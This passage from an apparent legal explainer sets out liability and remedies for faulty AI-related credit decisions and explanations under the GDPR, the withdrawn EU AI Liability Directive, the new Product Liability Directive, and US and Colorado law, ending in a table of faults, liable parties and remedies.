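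Unlike an individual claimant, a data protection authority can fine a controller for breaching people's rights of access, up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. UK law has kept a similar system, and its right to compensation expressly covers distress.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made claims about AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the GDPR therefore depend on national law, which can be unfavourable to claimants. In Germany, for instance, the general law of negligence does not usually cover purely financial losses, although a lender may owe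 separate duties to someone negotiating a contract with it.

The new Product Liability Directive does not fill this gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so a developer could be liable for a defective language model without proof of fault. But it covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, neither purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough for a claim on its own, so the applicant who spent $350 on useless refinancing could not recover the money under the directive.

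### Faults and remedies

| Fault | Who is liable | Who can claim or enforce | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong reason in a US credit notice | The lender, unless it proves an inadvertent error | The applicant, a class, federal agencies or a state attorney general | Actual damages, capped punitive damages, legal fees and court orders |
| Defective US notice about a consumer report | The firm that used the report | In most courts, only government agencies | Penalties and orders |
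| Bad advice that a US applicant acted on | The firm that sent it, if it was careless or the advice was deceptive | The applicant, or the government under deception law | Money lost by relying on the advice, or penalties |
| Expired advice | Usually nobody, unless the firm made a promise or knew of the coming change | The applicant | Enforcement of the promise, or money lost by relying on it |
| Wrong reason in a Colorado disclosure | The deployer | The attorney general | Usually 60 days to cure, then penalties |
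| Discrimination hidden by a wrong reason in the US | The deployer, and possibly the developer or a vendor acting as its agent | The applicant or a government agency | Damages under discrimination law, which Colorado courts divide by fault |
| False explanation under EU or UK data protection law | The controller | The person, or the data protection authority | Compensation for proven harm, or fines |
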